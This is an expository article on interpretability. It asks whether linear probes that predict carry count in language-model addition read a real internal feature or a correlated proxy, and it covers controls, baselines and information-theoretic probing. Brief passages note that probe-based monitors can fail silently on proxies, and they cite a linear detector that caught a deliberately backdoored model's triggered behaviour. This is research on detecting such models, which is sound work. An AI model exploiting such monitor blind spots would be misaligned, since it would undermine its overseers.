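# Do linear probes for carry count and other difficulty measures find real features or correlated proxies?

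## Probes, carry count and the question they raise

A linear probe is a linear regression or linear classifier trained to predict a chosen quantity from a neural network's internal activity. Probes can recover a word's part of speech from a language model, or a speaker's identity from a speech model. Researchers also use them to predict how hard a problem is from the network's internal state as it takes in the problem. Addition is a convenient test case because one simple measure of its difficulty is the number of times a person would have to carry. If a probe predicts that number well, the network may be computing it and relying on it, or its internal state may only contain something that correlates with it.

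Monitoring a model with a probe assumes that the correlation holds in cases nobody has checked. If the probe detects a proxy, it can fail without any visible sign when the proxy no longer tracks the real quantity. Steering a model by pushing its internal state along the probe's direction requires more than a correlation, because the push changes whatever that direction actually represents.

### How a linear probe works

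A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, each of which produces lists of numbers, the activations. In a transformer, the design behind today's language models, the text first becomes a row of tokens (words, fragments of words, or small groups of digits). Every token position has its own vector, typically some thousands of numbers long, which the layers read from and add to. This vector is the residual stream. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on network internals, layer $\ell$ updates it like this:

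$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

The attention part (Attn) brings in information from other token positions. The MLP, a small network inside the layer, then transforms each position separately, starting from $h'_\ell$, the vector after attention's output has been added. Because layers add to the stream, an early layer's output can still be present much later. A probe at layer 20 may therefore detect something that layer 3 added and no layer in between has used.

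To fit a probe, a researcher runs the network on a set of problems, saves the vector $h$ at one layer and one token position for each, and notes the true value of the target next to it. The fitting procedure then looks for a list of weights $w$ and a constant $b$ that bring

$$\text{prediction} = w \cdot h + b$$

as close as possible to the true values. The product $w \cdot h$ multiplies each number in $h$ by its own weight and adds up the results. Geometrically, $w$ is a direction in the space of activations, and the prediction depends only on how far $h$ lies along it. If the target is a category, the probe has one set of weights per category and turns the resulting scores into probabilities. The network's own weights stay frozen throughout.

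A probe with thousands of weights and perhaps a few hundred training problems can fit those problems by luck, so it should be judged only on new ones. Probes that predict categories are usually scored by accuracy, the share of correct predictions, which means little unless we know how often a blind guess would be right. Probes that predict numbers are often scored by $R^2$, which is one minus the ratio of the probe's squared error to the squared error of always predicting the average. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always predicting the average. Rank correlation ignores the exact values and measures how well the probe orders the problems, which is often all we need from an estimate of difficulty.

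*Addition in Four Movements* (Yan, 2025) is a typical example. Yan gave the 32-layer language model LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct prompts of the form "Calculate: num1 + num2 =" and saved the activations at the last token, where the model has to start its answer. Separate probes at each layer predicted whether a three-digit addition carries in the units, tens or hundreds. Each of the three datasets had 1,000 problems, balanced so that guessing scores 50%, with a fifth held out for testing. Accuracy began to rise around layer 14 and was close to 100% by layer 19. Yan explicitly says that this doesn't prove the model uses the carries when it answers.

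The method dates from about 2016, when Alain and Bengio attached linear probes to image classifiers in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. They compared the probes to thermometers, which can take readings in many places without disturbing what they measure. The probes predicted the same labels that the network was learning to predict. In ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, probe error fell at almost every step, from 99% at the input to 31% at the last block of layers.

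A later layer cannot contain more information about the image than the layers before it, so Alain and Bengio interpret a probe as measuring how easily a linear classifier can extract that information. Likewise, in addition, the digits in the prompt already determine the number of carries, so a successful probe shows only that by some layer a weighted sum is enough to recover it. Even this may not come from training, since on handwritten digits, layers with random weights reduced the probe's error from 8% to 2%.

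Most of the probing research that followed was about grammar in language models. Belinkov (2021) reviewed it in *Probing Classifiers* and raised a lasting objection. Researchers train the network on one task and then separately train the probe on another, so the network's own task plays no part in the probe's score. A high score shows that the activations are correlated with the property, but not that the property affects the network's output. Belinkov cites experiments that tested for such an effect by altering the activations, and their results were mixed. He also notes that the experimenter has to choose the property in advance. A probe for carry count can therefore only estimate carry count, whether or not the network uses that number.

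### Carry bits and carry count

To add 47 and 85, we start with the units column, where 7 + 5 = 12, so we write 2 and carry 1 to the tens. There 4 + 8 + 1 = 13, so we write 3 and carry 1 to the hundreds, which gives 132. A column's carry bit is 1 if the column produces a carry and 0 otherwise, so both carry bits here are 1. The carry count, $K$, is the sum of the carry bits, so here $K = 2$.

Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, writes the procedure out in general. Number the columns from the right, starting at 0. Let $a_i$ and $b_i$ be the two digits in column $i$ and $c_i$ the carry that comes into it, with $c_0 = 0$. Then the answer digit $y_i$ and the carry that goes out are

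$$y_i = (a_i + b_i + c_i) \bmod 10, \qquad c_{i+1} = \lfloor (a_i + b_i + c_i)/10 \rfloor$$

and $K$ is the sum of all the outgoing carries. If every digit from 0 to 9 is equally likely, about 30% of two-column additions have $K = 0$, 45% have $K = 1$ and 25% have $K = 2$. A probe that ignored the activations and always answered "one" would have an accuracy of 45%.

Studies of human arithmetic give some support for treating $K$ as a measure of difficulty. *Categorical and continuous*, a study of brain activity during addition, summarizes earlier experiments in which people were slower and made more errors when an addition required a carry. *Looking into the Calculating Mind*, a review of eye-tracking research, reports the same for response times. Both compare carrying with not carrying, so they support a count only indirectly. The children's mental arithmetic test in *School based working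 memory training* does grade questions by the count, with separate types for two-digit additions with no carry, one carry and two carries.

For language models, there is a more specific reason to count carries. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) gave long additions to leading 2025 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. Many of the mistakes fell on what they call close carries, columns where the digits sum to 9 or 10. The models carried when the sum was 9 or failed to carry when it was 10. They seemed to err on each such column independently with some probability $p$, so the chance of getting a problem with $n$ close carries right is $(1-p)^n$. At $p = 0.02$, that is 82% for ten close carries and 67% for twenty. *Close enough?* (2026) found that a model's accuracy in multiplication also mostly falls as the number of carrying columns grows.

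The number $n$ in that formula is not the same as $K$, because it excludes easy carries such as 9 + 8 and includes columns that sum to 9, which might not carry. The mismatch also appears in other results. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, tested two models on three-digit additions and found that they tended to get the hundreds digit right only when the tens digits alone determined the carry into it. By that rule, 252 + 163 is easy even though $K = 1$, and 256 + 142 is hard even though it has no carries, because its tens digits sum to 9 and the carry into the hundreds depends on the units digits.

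Dalton's results are even harder to reconcile with $K$ as a measure of difficulty. Across three training stages of the model Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, problems with a carry through every column were the easiest (96.8–100% correct), and the hardest were those with digit patterns that suggest carrying but form no long chain (65.6–73.8%). $K$ is therefore a rough measure of difficulty, but it is useful for studying probes because researchers can compute it, and everything that correlates with it, exactly for any problem. They can seldom do this for the difficulty of a word problem or a proof.

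### Four meanings of "the model tracks K"

When a probe for $K$ scores well, it is tempting to report that the model tracks the carry count. That sentence can mean at least four things:

1. $K$ is decodable: a probe predicts it from the activations on problems outside the training set.
2. The activations encode $K$ as a quantity of its own: something in them varies with $K$ itself, over and above the other quantities from which one could work $K$ out.
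3. The network uses $K$: changing the encoded value inside the network changes its behaviour in the way that the meaning of $K$ predicts.
4. $K$ belongs to the basic vocabulary of the computation, or is, as some would put it, a semantic primitive: a complete account of what the network does has to mention $K$ and cannot swap it for a combination of simpler quantities.

Each claim is stronger than the one before. A carry count can easily be decodable without being encoded, since the network might store only the separate carry bits, which the probe then adds up. The network might also store a proxy, a different quantity that happens to correlate with the count. In *Beyond Decodability*, Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) describe a probe that labels words as nouns, verbs and so on with 85% accuracy. Many words nearly always belong to one category, so the probe could do well even if the activations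 held only the identity of the word. In a speech model, their probes recovered the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%, but they conclude that this difference doesn't definitively show which of the two matters more to the representation.

Even if the activations encode $K$ separately, the network may not use it, because later layers need not read what earlier ones write. In Dalton's experiments, for example, probes recovered single carry bits from Olmo's activations, but attempts to change those bits inside the model did not reliably change the answer in the right way. Barez and colleagues list "the model uses *P*" among the conclusions that a probe alone cannot support. They accept that decodability can be enough for a detector, and cite a simple linear one that picked out the triggered behaviour of a deliberately backdoored model almost perfectly, with no account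 of the mechanism. But their definition of a feature requires it to be "causally relevant" as well as predictive, so anyone who calls $K$ a feature is also claiming that the network uses it.

Showing that a network uses $K$ does not establish the fourth claim, that $K$ is basic. A person adding on paper might count the carries on their fingers and check the sum again if there are more than three. This person uses $K$, but a full description of what they do could refer only to the carry bits and an instruction to add them up, with $K$ as shorthand. Calling $K$ basic means that no such description of the network would be adequate. Whether that is true depends on what one counts as simpler, which no single probe or intervention can decide.

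### Addition does not need the total

The formulas for $y_i$ and $c_{i+1}$ use the digits of one column and the carry that enters it, but not the total number of carries, $K$. The only thing about the carries that affects the answer is where they fall, and $K$ leaves that out. For example, 38 + 26 = 64 and 83 + 62 = 145 have the same digits with the columns swapped, and $K = 1$ in both. The carry raises the tens digit in the first sum but creates a new hundreds digit in the second. A network that held only $K$ would lack the information needed to write either answer.

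A trained network doesn't have to add in columns, and Dalton does not assume that Olmo does. But without that assumption, anyone who claims that Olmo relies on $K$ needs to explain what other method it uses and what role $K$ plays in that method.

A model is more likely to use a carry count for something other than computing the sum. For example, an early estimate of difficulty could help determine when a model stops reasoning in writing and answers. Dalton found that the final version of Olmo kept getting more answers right as its limit on written tokens increased, particularly on longer additions, and such an estimate would be useful in that situation. A carry count could also affect the model's confidence in its answer.

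In one experiment, a signal related to carrying did guide how a model produced its answer, but only because the experimenters set it up to do so. Masked diffusion models can fill in the blanks of an answer in any order, whereas ordinary language models go from left to right. *The Confidence Shortcut* (2026) fitted a linear probe for whether a digit's incoming carry could already be worked out from the adjacent column, and used the probe to choose which digit the model would fill in next. On 180 additions, using this information raised one model's score from 141 correct answers to 180 and lowered another's from 175 to 167.

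To be testable, a claim that $K$ is a feature should therefore specify which later part of the network reads it and what effect that has. For example, if $K$ feeds the model's confidence, then raising the supposed $K$ inside the network while it computes 52 + 23, which has no carries, should lower the model's confidence but leave the answer at 75. If the answer becomes 85, the experimenter has changed the carry into the tens column instead.

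## Why carry count can be read out without being represented

A linear probe can predict $K$ accurately from a network that has no feature for $K$. An adding network probably represents digits and carry bits anyway, and $K$ is such a simple function of these that the probe can compute it from them. The calculations below show how accurate such a probe can be. Those without a cited source are original and assume that every digit from 0 to 9 is equally likely and independent of the others. For two-digit numbers, anyone can check them by going through all 10,000 pairs, from 00 + 00 to 99 + 99.

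### Adding up the carry bits

Suppose a network stores the two carry bits of a two-column addition in two separate activations, because each bit is needed to compute one digit of the answer. A probe can then predict $K$ perfectly by giving those two activations a weight of 1 and all others a weight of 0. The probe adds the bits together, even though the network never does.

The carry bits don't need activations of their own. If $w_j \cdot h + b_j$ predicts the carry bit $c_j$ for each of $m$ columns, then

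$$\Big(\sum_{j=1}^{m} w_j\Big) \cdot h + \sum_{j=1}^{m} b_j \;\approx\; \sum_{j=1}^{m} c_j = K$$

The left side is again one list of weights and one constant, so it is a linear probe for $K$. Ordinary least squares, the standard way of fitting a linear regression, finds exactly this probe. Its fitted weights depend linearly on the target values, so the weights for a sum of targets are the sum of the weights for each target. Someone who has already fitted probes to all the carry bits learns nothing more about the network by fitting a probe to $K$ on the same data.

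The new probe can score higher than the probes for the separate bits, so it may still look like a discovery. *Cascade-free sequences, dispersion index, and state avoidance for stateful digit-wise operations* (Moj, 2026) sorts the possible digit pairs in a column into three classes. In base 10, 45 of the 100 pairs always produce a carry, 45 never do, and the 10 pairs that sum to 9 produce one only if a carry comes in. A column therefore carries with probability 0.55 after a carry and 0.45 otherwise. *Carries, Shuffling and An Amazing Matrix* (Diaconis and Fulman, 2008) describes such a sequence of carries as a Markov chain, meaning that each carry depends on the earlier ones only through the one just before it.

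Neighbouring carries tend to agree, so $K$ varies more than a sum of unrelated bits would. If the bit probes' errors are unrelated, the variance of their sum grows more slowly than the variance of $K$ as we add columns. In long additions, bit probes with an $R^2$ of 0.90 and unrelated errors add up to a probe for $K$ with an $R^2$ of 0.92. A higher $R^2$ for $K$ than for any single carry bit is therefore not evidence that the network computes $K$.

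A linear probe can read out any other weighted sum of the carry bits just as easily, such as the number of carries in odd columns minus the number in even columns, or three times the units carry plus the hundreds carry. Few people would conclude that the network represents these quantities, and the summation argument gives no reason to treat $K$ differently.

The argument requires probes that predict each bit as a number close to 0 or 1, but Yan's probes were classifiers, which only need to put a score on the right side of a cutoff. If the scores vary a lot among problems with a carry, one carry with a high score can add as much to the sum as two with low scores, and the sum will be a poor estimate of $K$.

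### Comparing digit sums

A probe can also get $K$ without any carry bits. Let $s(x)$ be the sum of the digits of $x$, so that $s(47) = 11$. For any two whole numbers,

$$9K = s(a) + s(b) - s(a+b)$$

Schneider and Schneider (2018), in *Digit sums and generating functions*, state this for every base, with the base minus one in place of 9, and leave the proof to the reader. To prove it, we write both numbers with an extra zero in front, so that a carry out of the last column has somewhere to go. In each column, the formulas for the answer digit and the outgoing carry then combine into

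$$a_i + b_i + c_i = y_i + 10\,c_{i+1}$$

Across all columns, the operand digits sum to $s(a) + s(b)$ and the answer digits sum to $s(a+b)$. Every carry leaves one column and enters the next, so the incoming carries sum to $K$, and so do the outgoing ones. This gives $s(a) + s(b) + K = s(a+b) + 10K$, which is the identity. Goodman-Strauss (2024), in *A remark on Pascal's Triangle*, explains more directly that a carry removes the value of the base from the digits and adds back 1, which in base 10 lowers the digit total by 9.

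For 47 + 85 = 132, the operand digits sum to 24 and the answer digits to 6. The difference is 18, so $K = 2$, as before. For 52 + 23 = 75, both sums are 12 and $K = 0$.

If weighted sums of the activations can recover the operand and answer digits, a probe can weight each operand digit by $1/9$ and each answer digit by $-1/9$ and get $K$ exactly. This works however the network found the answer. A network that had memorized all 10,000 two-digit additions as a lookup table would never compute a carry, but a probe on its digits would predict $K$ with an $R^2$ of 1.

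This works only if all the digits are available at the position the probe reads. *The Lookahead Limitation* tests for this with separate linear probes for the hundreds, tens and units digits of the answer, all at the token where the model has to produce the hundreds digit. A model that writes one digit per token could compute the tens and units digits at later tokens. Llama 3, which has a single token for every number up to 999, has to produce all three digits of a three-digit answer at once.

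On problems that the model gets wrong, the digit-sum readout and a real count give different values. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) assumes that the model adds each column's own digits correctly, so it attributes an answer digit that is 1 too low to a lost carry. Suppose a model loses the units carry in 47 + 85 and answers 122. It has then made one carry, although the true $K$ is 2. The addends' digits sum to 24 and the answer's digits now sum to 5 instead of 6, so a probe that uses the model's own digits would predict $(24 - 5)/9$, or about 2.11, which is slightly higher than if the model had kept the carry.

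The two are equal on every correct answer, so no choice of problems can separate them there, whereas a correlation usually has exceptions that an experimenter can look for. $K$ also exactly equals other quantities that look nothing like a count of carries. Goodman-Strauss discusses an 1852 theorem by Kummer, which implies that the number of carries in the binary addition $i + j$ is the number of times 2 divides $(i+j)!/(i!\,j!)$. For example, 3 + 1 is 11 + 01 in binary, which has two carries, and $4!/(3!\,1!) = 4$ is divisible by 2 twice. To decide which of these descriptions fits a network, we have to look at how it computes the number.

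### Using only the operand digits

The early layers of a network may represent only the digits of the problem, without any carry bits or answer digits. A weighted sum of the problem's digits can't give $K$ exactly, but it approximates it surprisingly well.

We can start with a single column, with digits $a$ and $b$ and answer digit $y$. The carry is

$$c = \frac{a + b - y}{10}$$

For 7 + 5, for example, $y = 2$ and $c = (12 - 2)/10 = 1$. If we know $a$ but not $b$, every value of $y$ is equally likely, and the same holds if we know $b$ but not $a$. A readout that gives each operand digit its own contribution and adds the two therefore can't predict $y$ at all. The best it can do is to use the average of $y$, which is 4.5:

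$$\text{prediction} = \frac{a}{10} + \frac{b}{10} - 0.45$$

A digit that is uniform on 0 to 9 has a variance of 8.25, so $a/10$ and $b/10$ each have a variance of 0.0825, and the prediction has a variance of 0.165. *Minimizing the number of carries in addition* (Alon, 2012) gives the probability of a carry in base $B$ as $(B-1)/2B$, which is 0.45 in base 10, so the variance of the carry is $0.45 \times 0.55 = 0.2475$. The readout's $R^2$ is therefore $0.165/0.2475 = 2/3$, and its correlation with the carry is about 0.82.

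The same proportion holds for any fixed number of columns. Let $A_j$, $B_j$ and $Y_j$ be the numbers formed by the last $j$ digits of $a$, $b$ and $a+b$. The carry out of those $j$ columns is $c_j = (A_j + B_j - Y_j)/10^j$. Adding this up over all $m$ columns gives

$$K = L(a) + L(b) - L(y)$$

where $y$ is the last $m$ digits of the answer and $L$ is a fixed weighted sum of a number's digits. For any given $a$, each possible $y$ comes from exactly one $b$, so $y$ is again unrelated to $a$, and by the same reasoning to $b$. The three terms have equal variance and are uncorrelated in pairs. The operands supply two of the three, which makes $2/3$ of the variance.

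With two columns, $L$ weights each units digit by 0.11 and each tens digit by 0.10. For 47 + 85, the best readout is $0.11 \times 12 + 0.10 \times 12 - 0.945$, or about 1.58, while the true carry count is 2. Rounding these predictions to the nearest whole number, and treating a 3 as a 2, gives the right count for 71% of two-column additions, compared with 45% for always answering "one".

The proof does not depend on the readout being linear in the digits. Any sum of a function of $a$ and a function of $b$ has an $R^2$ of at most $2/3$, however complicated the two functions are. A higher $R^2$ on problems of one length means that the activations contain something that depends on both operands together.

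That something can be very simple. Many networks contain units that pass on their weighted input if it is positive and output 0 otherwise. Two of them are enough for the carry in one column:

$$c = \max(0,\, a + b - 9) - \max(0,\, a + b - 10)$$

A layer with random weights also contains many units that mix the two operands, and a probe can combine these units to approximate the carry. Exceeding the $2/3$ ceiling is therefore not evidence that training had any effect, and an untrained network is a better baseline.

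The ceiling also doesn't apply to classification accuracy. In one column there is a carry exactly when $a + b$ is at least 10, so a linear classifier with a cutoff between 9 and 10 is always correct, even though a linear regression on the same sum has an $R^2$ of only $2/3$. For two columns, there is a carry into the hundreds exactly when $A_2 + B_2 \geq 100$, which also compares a weighted sum of digits with a cutoff. A linear classifier can read out any single carry bit this way, provided that the activations encode the digits precisely enough.

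Yan's near-perfect carry classifiers could therefore, in principle, have relied on the operand digits alone. If so, the rise in accuracy from layer 14 would show when those digits reached the last token in a usable form, not when the model computed a carry. A linear classifier can't get the carry count from the digits alone, because two-column problems with $K = 1$ include both those that carry only in the units and those that carry only in the tens, and problems with $K = 0$ lie between these two groups.

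### The form of the digits

So far we have assumed that a weighted sum of activations can recover each digit's value. This works if, for example, the network has ten activations per column and switches on the one for the digit present. Language models seem to represent digits more compactly.

Levy and Geva (2025), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, gave Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B the numbers up to 2,000 and saved the activations at the last token of each number. They trained a probe for each digit position on 1,800 of the numbers and tested it on the other 200. Each probe maps the activations linearly to a point in two dimensions, and the angle of that point gives the digit, with 0 to 9 arranged around a circle. Averaged over layers from the third onward, the probes got every digit of a number right 91% of the time in Llama and 92% in Mistral. Probes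 for most other bases were right less than 20% of the time, and probes that read the whole number from a single circle were right less than 1% of the time.

Levy and Geva also tested whether Llama uses the circles. They reversed both coordinates of a digit, which moves it to the opposite side of its circle and so adds or subtracts 5. They did this at layer 3 on prompts such as "375 + 0 =", where flipping the tens digit should change the answer to 325. The model gave the exact intended number in 10% to 15% of cases, depending on the digit, and about half of its answers were at least close. A comparable change along a linear direction for the number's size succeeded less than 1% of the time. The circles evidently have some effect on the answer, but Levy and Geva acknowledge that the model may also represent the number in other ways.

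A linear regression recovers a digit's value poorly from a circle because 9 is next to 0. The best weighted sum of the two coordinates explains $1/(2\sin^2(\pi/10))$, or 5.24, of the digit's variance of 8.25, which is an $R^2$ of about 0.63. All the results above shrink accordingly. If each operand digit lies on its own circle, a readout of $K$ from them reaches about 0.42 instead of 0.67. If the answer digits do too, the digit-sum method gives about 0.63 instead of 1, ignoring any extra leading digit. A second circle on which the digits repeat every 5 would raise the $R^2$ for a digit's value from 0.63 to 0.81. A low score for $K$ could therefore just mean that the digits are in a form that a linear probe reads badly.

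A linear classifier has less trouble with a circle, because on a clean circle each digit is the point furthest in its own direction, and the weights for that digit can follow this direction. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) nevertheless describes a linear probe that was trained to predict the first digit of Gemma 2B IT's answers to three-digit additions and failed at all 26 layers. The paper interprets the failure as support for circular digits, which would follow if the probe had to predict the digit's value as a single number. But the probe had only 560 training examples (70% of 800 problems), so its failure is weak evidence about the shape.

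$K$ also depends on the base in which we write the numbers. In base 9, 47 and 85 are written as 52 and 104, and adding them produces no carry. A network that treated each of Llama's three-digit tokens as one symbol would in effect be adding in base 1,000, where 47 + 85 has no carry either. Levy and Geva's results make base 10 the natural choice for these two models, but for another model we would need to check the base before asking whether it counts carries.

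### What else varies with the carry count

There are other possible proxies besides the digits and carry bits. Some are inputs, which follow from the problem before any addition is done, some are intermediate results of column addition, and some are consequences, which exist only once there is an answer. The table gives the $R^2$ of a linear regression that predicts $K$ from each of these alone in two-column additions.

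| Quantity | Kind | $R^2$ for $K$ |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of all operand digits | Input | 0.67 |
| Sizes of the two operands | Input | 0.37 |
| Number of columns summing to 9 | Input | 0.03 (negative correlation) |
| Carry out of the units column | Intermediate | 0.55 |
| Longest carry chain | Intermediate | 0.72 |
| Extra digit in the answer | Consequence | 0.55 |
| Sum of the answer's digits | Consequence | 0.26 (negative correlation) |
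| Model's error rate | Consequence | Depends on the model |

Operand length does not help predict $K$ among two-column problems because it is the same for all of them, but in a mixed set it becomes one of the most important inputs. Diaconis and Fulman's formula for the average number of carries gives 0.45 for one column, 0.945 for two and 4.94 for ten, or roughly half a carry per column. If both operands have the same length, drawn uniformly from 1 to 10 digits, length alone predicts $K$ with an $R^2$ of 0.56. Adding the operand digits raises the $R^2$ to about 0.85, well above the ceiling for a fixed length. *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2025) defines the difficulty of an addition as the length of its longer operand, so a probe for difficulty and a probe for $K$ would be hard to tell apart on such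 a set.

Columns that sum to 9 hardly correlate with $K$, but they determine how far a single carry can travel. For example, 555 + 555 and 999 + 001 both have $K = 3$. Every column in 555 + 555 produces its own carry, whereas in 999 + 001 the carry from the units column passes through the other two, so the hundreds column depends on digits two places away.

*Explicitly Encoding Structural Symmetry is Key to Length Generalization in Arithmetic Tasks* (2024), by Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues, compares how the number of carries in a row and the total number of carries affect the accuracy of a small transformer trained on numbers of up to five digits. On longer numbers, accuracy barely fell as the number of carries in a row increased, but it fell sharply as the number of columns that passed on a carry increased.

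This is hard to notice on random problems. By Moj's formula, no column passes on a carry in 83% of five-column additions and 65% of ten-column ones. A random test set therefore contains few long chains, and a probe for $K$ could do well on it while ignoring them. Separating the two requires problems that match on one and differ on the other.

The consequences of carrying can explain a probe's success only where the network has already computed the relevant part of the answer. In a two-column addition, for example, the answer's extra digit is the carry out of the tens, so a probe for $K$ in a late layer may be detecting the answer's length. The model's error rate could also help explain a probe's success if the activations contain some signal of how likely the answer is to be wrong. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* looks for such a signal by testing whether probes for the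 model's answer and for the correct answer can together predict a mistake.

Such a signal would be more useful than $K$ for deciding when to distrust a model, but it wouldn't be a carry count. Olmo did best on additions with a carry in every column, so a probe that had learned to infer a high $K$ from signs of a likely error would give its lowest estimates on those problems, where $K$ is highest.

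## Did the probe or the architecture supply the answer?

A probe is itself a trained model, so it may have learned from its own training examples to work out $K$ from the digits. The network's architecture can also help the probe, even before the network is trained. In either case, the probe could score well even if the network had learned nothing about carrying. Researchers use several baselines to measure how much of a probe's score these effects explain.

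### Random labels

To measure how much a probe can learn by itself, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave probes a task that the network can't have learned. Their probes predicted parts of speech, with 45 possible tags, from the activations of ELMo, a language model from 2018. For the control task, they drew a random tag for each word in the vocabulary and kept it fixed, so that "table" might count as an adverb wherever it appeared. A probe can get such tags right only by recognizing the word and memorizing its tag. They defined selectivity as the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

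A linear probe got 97.2% of the real tags and 71.2% of the random ones right, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units got 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The larger probe was hardly more accurate on the real tags but much better at memorizing the random ones, so its score is weaker evidence about ELMo. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered accuracy on the real tags by only 0.1 points.

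The larger probe also often mislabelled singular names that end in "s", such as "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co.", as plural. Hewitt and Liang suspect that it detected signs of a plural and signs of a name separately and then combined them. A flexible probe for $K$ could combine digits in the same way, computing the carries itself rather than reading them from the model.

Accuracy on the control task depends on the network as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that the control accuracy of three kinds of probe fell substantially when the researchers switched to a network with random weights. Selectivity therefore depends partly on how easily a probe can identify the input. When Hewitt and Liang compared two layers of ELMo, the linear probe was slightly less accurate on the second layer (96.6%) than on the first (97.2%), but its selectivity was higher on the second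 (31.4). They suggest that the first layer's advantage may only mean that words are easier to identify there.

*Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) shows how a control can change the conclusion drawn from probe scores. The paper studies function vectors, which are directions that make a language model perform a task, such as naming an object's colour, when added to its activations. To test whether the activations already contained the answers, Nadaf trained probes with a hidden layer for 12 tasks in six models. A prediction counted as right if the correct token was among the probe's ten highest-ranked ones. On object colours, the probes scored between 0.82 and 0.88 across the six models, but the same kind of probe scored between 0.88 and 0.99 when trained on colours assigned to the objects at random. In the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, the scores were 0.824 on the real task and 0.882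 on the control. Nadaf had required a lead of at least 0.05 over the control and so rejected all six results as false positives.

The task had only about eight colours, so a probe could put the common ones in its top ten for any object. The test objects did not appear in the training data, so the control probes can't have memorized their labels and must have relied on which labels were common. This control therefore differs from Hewitt and Liang's, which tests memorization.

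Nadaf also says that no decoder could recover the colour in three of the models. The test can't establish this, because a probe could get the same top-ten score by finding the colour or by listing eight colours every time. On a task with more varied answers, naming a word's first letter, a probe on the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B scored 0.912 against 0.346 for the control.

Carry count also has few values, so it is just as easy to choose a misleading score. A two-column addition has zero, one or two carries, so a probe that always answered "one" would score 100% if we counted every prediction within one of the true count as right.

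### A control for carry count

Hewitt and Liang's control works because words recur. A word like "table" appears in both the training and test data, so the probe can memorize its tag in training and reuse it in the test. Additions rarely recur, so if we shuffled the values of $K$ among all problems, the probe would have nothing memorized to reuse. Such a control only shows how well a probe can do from label frequencies alone, as in Nadaf's experiment.

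New additions reuse the same ten digits, so we can make control labels by drawing a random permutation of the digits, applying it to both numbers, and counting the carries in the new sum. Suppose the permutation turns 4 into 1, 7 into 3, 8 into 9 and 5 into 0. Then 47 + 85 becomes 13 + 90, which has one carry. The network still receives 47 + 85, but the control label is 1, whereas the true $K$ is 2.

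If every digit is equally likely, this scrambled count has exactly the same distribution as $K$. If the numbers have no leading zeros, the permutation should leave 0 in place, or the distribution will shift. The scrambled count also follows the same rule as $K$, but with the digits ranked in an arbitrary order. A probe that could tell the digits apart but had no information that 8 is larger than 7 would predict both counts equally well on average. Some permutations happen to keep the digits nearly in order or nearly in reverse, so it is best to use twenty or more and look at the range of scores.

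If the score for $K$ lies within that range, the probe could have learned almost any carrying rule from those activations, so its success with the real one is not informative. A clearly higher score for $K$ means the probe learns the real rule from the activations better than it learns an arbitrary variant. But this could be because the network arranges digits by size, which would be useful for many things besides carrying.

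Additions of mixed length need a further control. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) addresses a similar problem. Its probes separate successful from failed hidden states, but a probe could do this by detecting a state's position and predicting the success rate for that position. One of the paper's controls therefore shuffles the real labels only among states at the same position. The paper measures AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random success above a random failure, which is 0.5 for guessing. All 50 main probes scored higher than their controls, by an average of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

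For addition, we can shuffle $K$ among problems of the same length. The control probe can still use length, which gave an $R^2$ of 0.56 for lengths from 1 to 10 digits. If the real probe scored 0.60 on such a set, at most 0.04 would come from distinguishing problems of the same length.

### Simple probes or the best probe?

Hewitt and Liang's results favour simple probes, which have less room to learn the task themselves. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue for the opposite policy. In their view, a probe estimates how much information the activations $R$ contain about a target $T$. The standard measure of this is mutual information:

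$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R)$$

Here $H(T)$ is our uncertainty about the target, in bits, before we look at the activations, and $H(T \mid R)$ is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. A poor probe leaves more uncertainty than necessary and underestimates the information, so we should always use the best probe we can find, however complex. On this view there is also no real difference between a probe that learns the task and one that finds the answer in the activations.

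A network's activations contain at most as much information about grammar as the input sentence, and exactly as much if different sentences always produce different activations. This follows from the data-processing inequality, the theorem behind Alain and Bengio's point that later layers can't add information. Pimentel and colleagues themselves call this consequence of the argument cynical.

Given the frequencies of 0, 1 and 2 carries in two-column additions, $H(K)$ is 1.54 bits. The digits determine $K$, so no uncertainty remains once we know them. Any network whose activations differ from problem to problem therefore contains all 1.54 bits, even if it is untrained. We know before running the experiment that a perfect probe would read $K$ without error from the full set of activations at every layer.

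Layers and networks can still differ in how easy the information is to extract. Pimentel and colleagues concede this, but say they know of no rigorous definition of "ease of extraction" and don't attempt one. They compared the multilingual language model BERT with fastText, which assigns each word a fixed vector regardless of context. BERT gave a higher estimate of the information about parts of speech in only five of eleven languages. In several of the others the estimated gain was negative, which the theorem rules out. They explain this by the difficulty of fitting the probes on limited data, which means that even their best probes were partly measuring ease of extraction.

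They also object that selectivity penalizes memorization. Knowing a language involves remembering facts about individual words, so a probe that is bad at memorizing may give a poor picture of what a model knows about grammar. The objection is weaker for addition, because there we want to find a rule that covers new problems.

The best-probe policy suits someone who wants to know whether the information is present, for instance because it might have been lost at other tokens. For $K$ the answer is usually trivial, and a restricted probe is more informative. Restricting the probe to weighted sums makes sense because attention and the MLP both begin by taking weighted sums of the vector they read, after rescaling it. If a linear probe can extract $K$, the next layer could too, though it may not do so. Later layers may also be able to extract a quantity that only a nonlinear probe can.

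### Counting the bits

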